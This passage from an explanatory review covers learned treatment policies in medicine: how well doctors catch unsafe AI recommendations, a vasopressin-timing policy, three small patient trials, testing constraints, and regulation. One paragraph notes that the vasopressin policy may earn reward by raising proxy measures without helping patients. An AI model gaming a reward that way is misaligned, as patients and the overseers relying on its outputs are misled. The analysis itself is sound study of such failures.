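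Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, which is close to the share of hazardous choices by the retrained AI Clinician. At the rates in the experiment, physicians would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so about 94% of their objections would be to safe advice. Physicians who kept finding that their objections were unnecessary might check less carefully and let through more than three unsafe recommendations.

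A policy can also repeat its mistake for as long as the patient stays in the same state. If clinicians had an independent 83% chance of stopping each of five successive unsafe recommendations, they would have only a 39% chance of stopping all five. The chance is higher while the same doctor is in charge, because a doctor who spotted the first would probably spot the next, but another doctor may take over when the shift changes.

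### When better advice looks wrong

Doctors can't reject every unusual recommendation, because a policy can improve their decisions only if it sometimes disagrees with them. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". The system's advice may lead to better outcomes on average but occasionally be harmful, and the user often cannot see why it differs from normal practice, so good and bad recommendations can look equally strange.

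Whether the doctor's judgement helps depends on how well it distinguishes the policy's helpful recommendations from its harmful ones. Suppose a policy departs from usual care for 1,000 patients, and that this raises the chance of survival by 1 percentage point for 700 of them and lowers it by 3 points for the other 300. Following all 1,000 recommendations would, on average, prevent seven deaths and cause nine.

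| What doctors do with the 1,000 departures | Lives saved | Lives lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 more deaths |
| Stop half of each kind | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 more death |
| Stop 29% of the good ones and 83% of the bad ones | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 fewer deaths |
| Stop all | 0 | 0 | No change |

With the rates from the experiment, the doctors turn a harmful policy into a beneficial one. But those rates come from comparing extreme overdoses and underdoses with conventional doses. Nobody has measured how well doctors can tell a new and better treatment from a subtle mistake. If they do no better than chance, their supervision reduces the harm only because the policy is used less often.

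Recommendations for sepsis are especially hard to judge because doctors disagree about how to treat it. Before seeing any advice, the physicians in the experiment prescribed widely different doses for the same patient. This may be why they would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

### When to start vasopressin

A policy is easier to judge if it answers one narrow question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) studied patients with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. Every hour, its policy decides only whether to start a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when blood pressure stays too low despite low to moderate doses of norepinephrine, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start.

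The team trained the policy on the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. They tested it on the records of 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table shows how its recommendations differed from the clinicians' decisions in the larger test group, with median values for patients who started the drug.

| | Clinicians | Policy |
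|---|---|---|
| Patients who would receive vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |

The policy can only choose whether to start vasopressin, which is a strict constraint on its actions. It cannot recommend a huge dose, stop norepinephrine or give so much fluid that it builds up in the lungs. The records contain many examples of both options, since clinicians started vasopressin in 3,186 of the 10,217 patients. But the constraint does not limit how many patients receive the drug. The policy would give it to about 5,700 more patients than clinicians did, and vasopressin can reduce blood flow to the gut and fingers.

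In hours when clinicians followed the policy's recommendations, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. If the treatment caused this difference, mortality would fall from 41%, the average in these hospitals, to roughly 36%, a very large benefit for a change in the timing and use of one existing drug.

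The estimate depends on choices that should not matter much if the effect is real. When the team used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or weighted the parts of the reward equally, the result was no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. These results make the size of any benefit very uncertain, though they do not rule one out.

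Confounding could also explain the difference. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured factor could account for all of it if linked to both agreement with the policy and survival by a ratio of about 1.46. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon clinicians controlled that source, for example by draining an abscess. Either could plausibly have links that strong. The team also tested for effects where there should be none and found none, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias.

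The policy might also start vasopressin early partly because of how the team defined the reward, which combines death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, so starting it can earn reward even if the patient is no better. The SOFA score may also fall, because its original form gives points for norepinephrine but none for vasopressin. The lower mortality is evidence that the reward definition is not the whole explanation, but it comes from the same records and can share their confounding.

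Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside. Their study does not cover the dose of vasopressin, how to wean patients off it or survivors' long-term outcomes. It also cannot show whether doctors who now give vasopressin to a third of these patients would accept advice to give it to nearly nine in ten.

### Three trials with patients

A system that performs well on past records may not perform well in a hospital. Festor and colleagues mention a kidney injury alert system that did well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

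Few learned treatment policies have been tested in prospective trials with people. Frost and colleagues reviewed how researchers had evaluated 50 offline policies in health care between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five of the studies used only old records, and two used a simulator. Only three included a prospective trial in people, and none of these involved sepsis or ventilation.

The largest hospital project of the three, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), tested a policy for insulin doses in Shanghai (*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*). Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) adjusted the electrical pulses that an implanted device sends to the brain (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*). The most recent trial, by Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), used an app to guide exercises for men who leaked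 urine after prostate surgery (*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*).

| | Insulin | Brain stimulation | Exercise app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Length | Up to 5 days | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes at monthly visits | 3 months |
| Limits on the policy | Training partly imitated doctors' doses | Never above the strength clinicians had set | Preset safety ranges and clinical rules |
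| Human check | Doctor confirmed doses twice a day | Clinical experts supervised every session | Clinician reviewed uncertain cases |
| Comparison | Same patients at the start | Same patients with constant or no stimulation | Same patients before the trial |
| Serious harm | No severe low glucose, no high glucose with ketosis | Not among the outcome measures | Not among the main outcomes |

#### Insulin in hospital

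During the insulin trial, average blood glucose fell from 200 to 155 milligrams per decilitre. Time in the target range rose from 61% on the first day to 86% on the last, while time below 70 stayed at about 1%. Severe low glucose meant a reading below 40 or an episode requiring another person's help.

These results are encouraging, but the trial had no control group, and hospital patients on standard meals and closely monitored insulin usually improve. When planning the trial, the team expected doctors' ordinary adjustments to lower glucose by 45 milligrams per decilitre, and glucose fell by the same amount under the policy. The trial therefore gives no evidence that the policy did better than doctors would have done without it.

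The trial was also too small to establish safety. Even if the policy caused severe low glucose in 5% of patients, there would be a 44% chance of no cases among 16 patients. The team also excluded pregnant women, people with planned surgery and others who are harder to dose.

Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. In an earlier test of the same system, adoption had reached 77.5% when doctors reviewed the advice again after at least two weeks of working with it. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust, but it could also mean that the doctors had begun to check the advice less carefully. Only a trial with some deliberately wrong recommendations, like the one with the mannequin, could distinguish these explanations.

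#### Stimulation every two seconds

The brain stimulation policy chose a new strength every two seconds, which is too fast for a doctor to approve each choice, so patient safety depended mostly on a limit on strength. The policy could set any strength from zero to the level that clinicians had chosen for constant stimulation, so it could undertreat a patient but never exceed that level.

The learned policies controlled the device for a total of about 15 hours across the four patients. They used 20% to 55% less energy than constant stimulation, and most measures of symptoms showed no significant difference. With so few patients, this is weak evidence that the policies worked as well as constant stimulation.

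The team added to the records of ordinary care by first letting a controller choose random strengths above a lower limit, so that the data covered more of the possible settings. Offline learning normally avoids experimentation, but this careful form of it was acceptable here because the effects appear within seconds and clinicians can reverse them.

The trial also gave the team a rare chance to check off-policy evaluation against real patients' results. For each patient, they built a model from past sessions, used it to predict how well six policies would perform, and compared the predictions with what happened in the clinic. These models generally ranked the policies better than two importance-sampling methods did. Hospitals could use the same approach for slower treatments, but each comparison would take days instead of minutes.

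#### Exercises after surgery

The exercise app had the most complete set of constraints. It could change a training plan only in small steps, such as 15 more minutes of exercise, and lost reward when it came close to a safety threshold. Clinicians could enter rules for individual patients, including contraindications and guideline limits. A clinician reviewed the plan when the model's confidence was low or the patient had a complicated condition.

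The median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. Many men recover some control in the months after surgery without such an app, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the policy. A poor exercise plan is much less dangerous than a wrong dose of insulin or vasopressor, so experience with this app is weak evidence about whether similar constraints would be enough in intensive care.

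### Testing the constraints themselves

All three trials tested a whole system, and none compared patients treated under the same policy with and without its constraints. When nothing went wrong, the results do not show whether the reason was a good policy, an effective constraint, an alert clinician or luck.

A hospital could start to test whether each constraint is too strict or too weak without any risk to patients. It could run the policy in the background, with its advice hidden from staff, and record how often each constraint changed a recommendation. Specialists could then review a mix of blocked and allowed recommendations without knowing which were which. A constraint would be too strict if they judged most of the recommendations it blocked harmless, and too weak if they found dangerous ones among those it allowed.

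This would still not show whether patients do better. That would require randomly assigning patients to different versions of the system. Leaving out a limit that trials strongly support, such as the one on tidal volume, would be hard to justify. But researchers could compare a strict filter with a prompt for the doctor to give a reason, particularly for conditional recommendations such as the volume of fluid in septic shock.

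Such a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1%. The three trials had 36 patients in total.

The IntelliLung ventilation project has 15 medical and technical partners, but Yousuf and colleagues report results only from old patient records, which cannot show how doctors would use the project's advice.

### What regulators ask for

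In the United States, researchers can test an unapproved device on patients under an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gao and colleagues obtained one for their stimulation system, along with approval from their university's ethics board. They explain that researchers have to demonstrate a controller's safety and expected performance before using it on patients, which is one reason they estimated each policy's results in advance. The exemption doesn't mean the FDA has found the treatment effective.

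Festor and colleagues write that software must meet demanding safety requirements even if it only advises doctors. These include rigorous testing and audits by notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess medical devices in Europe. Regulators also require a clear statement of the software's intended purpose. Festor and colleagues suggest that for some systems this statement should let junior doctors use the advice only when they can reach a senior colleague.

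Evidence for a constrained policy has to cover its rules as well as the learned part. If a developer changes a filter to match a new guideline, the system will give different recommendations from the ones tested with doctors and patients. A small change to a dose limit may need only a check against old records, but a new blood pressure target could alter treatment for thousands of patients and may need another trial.
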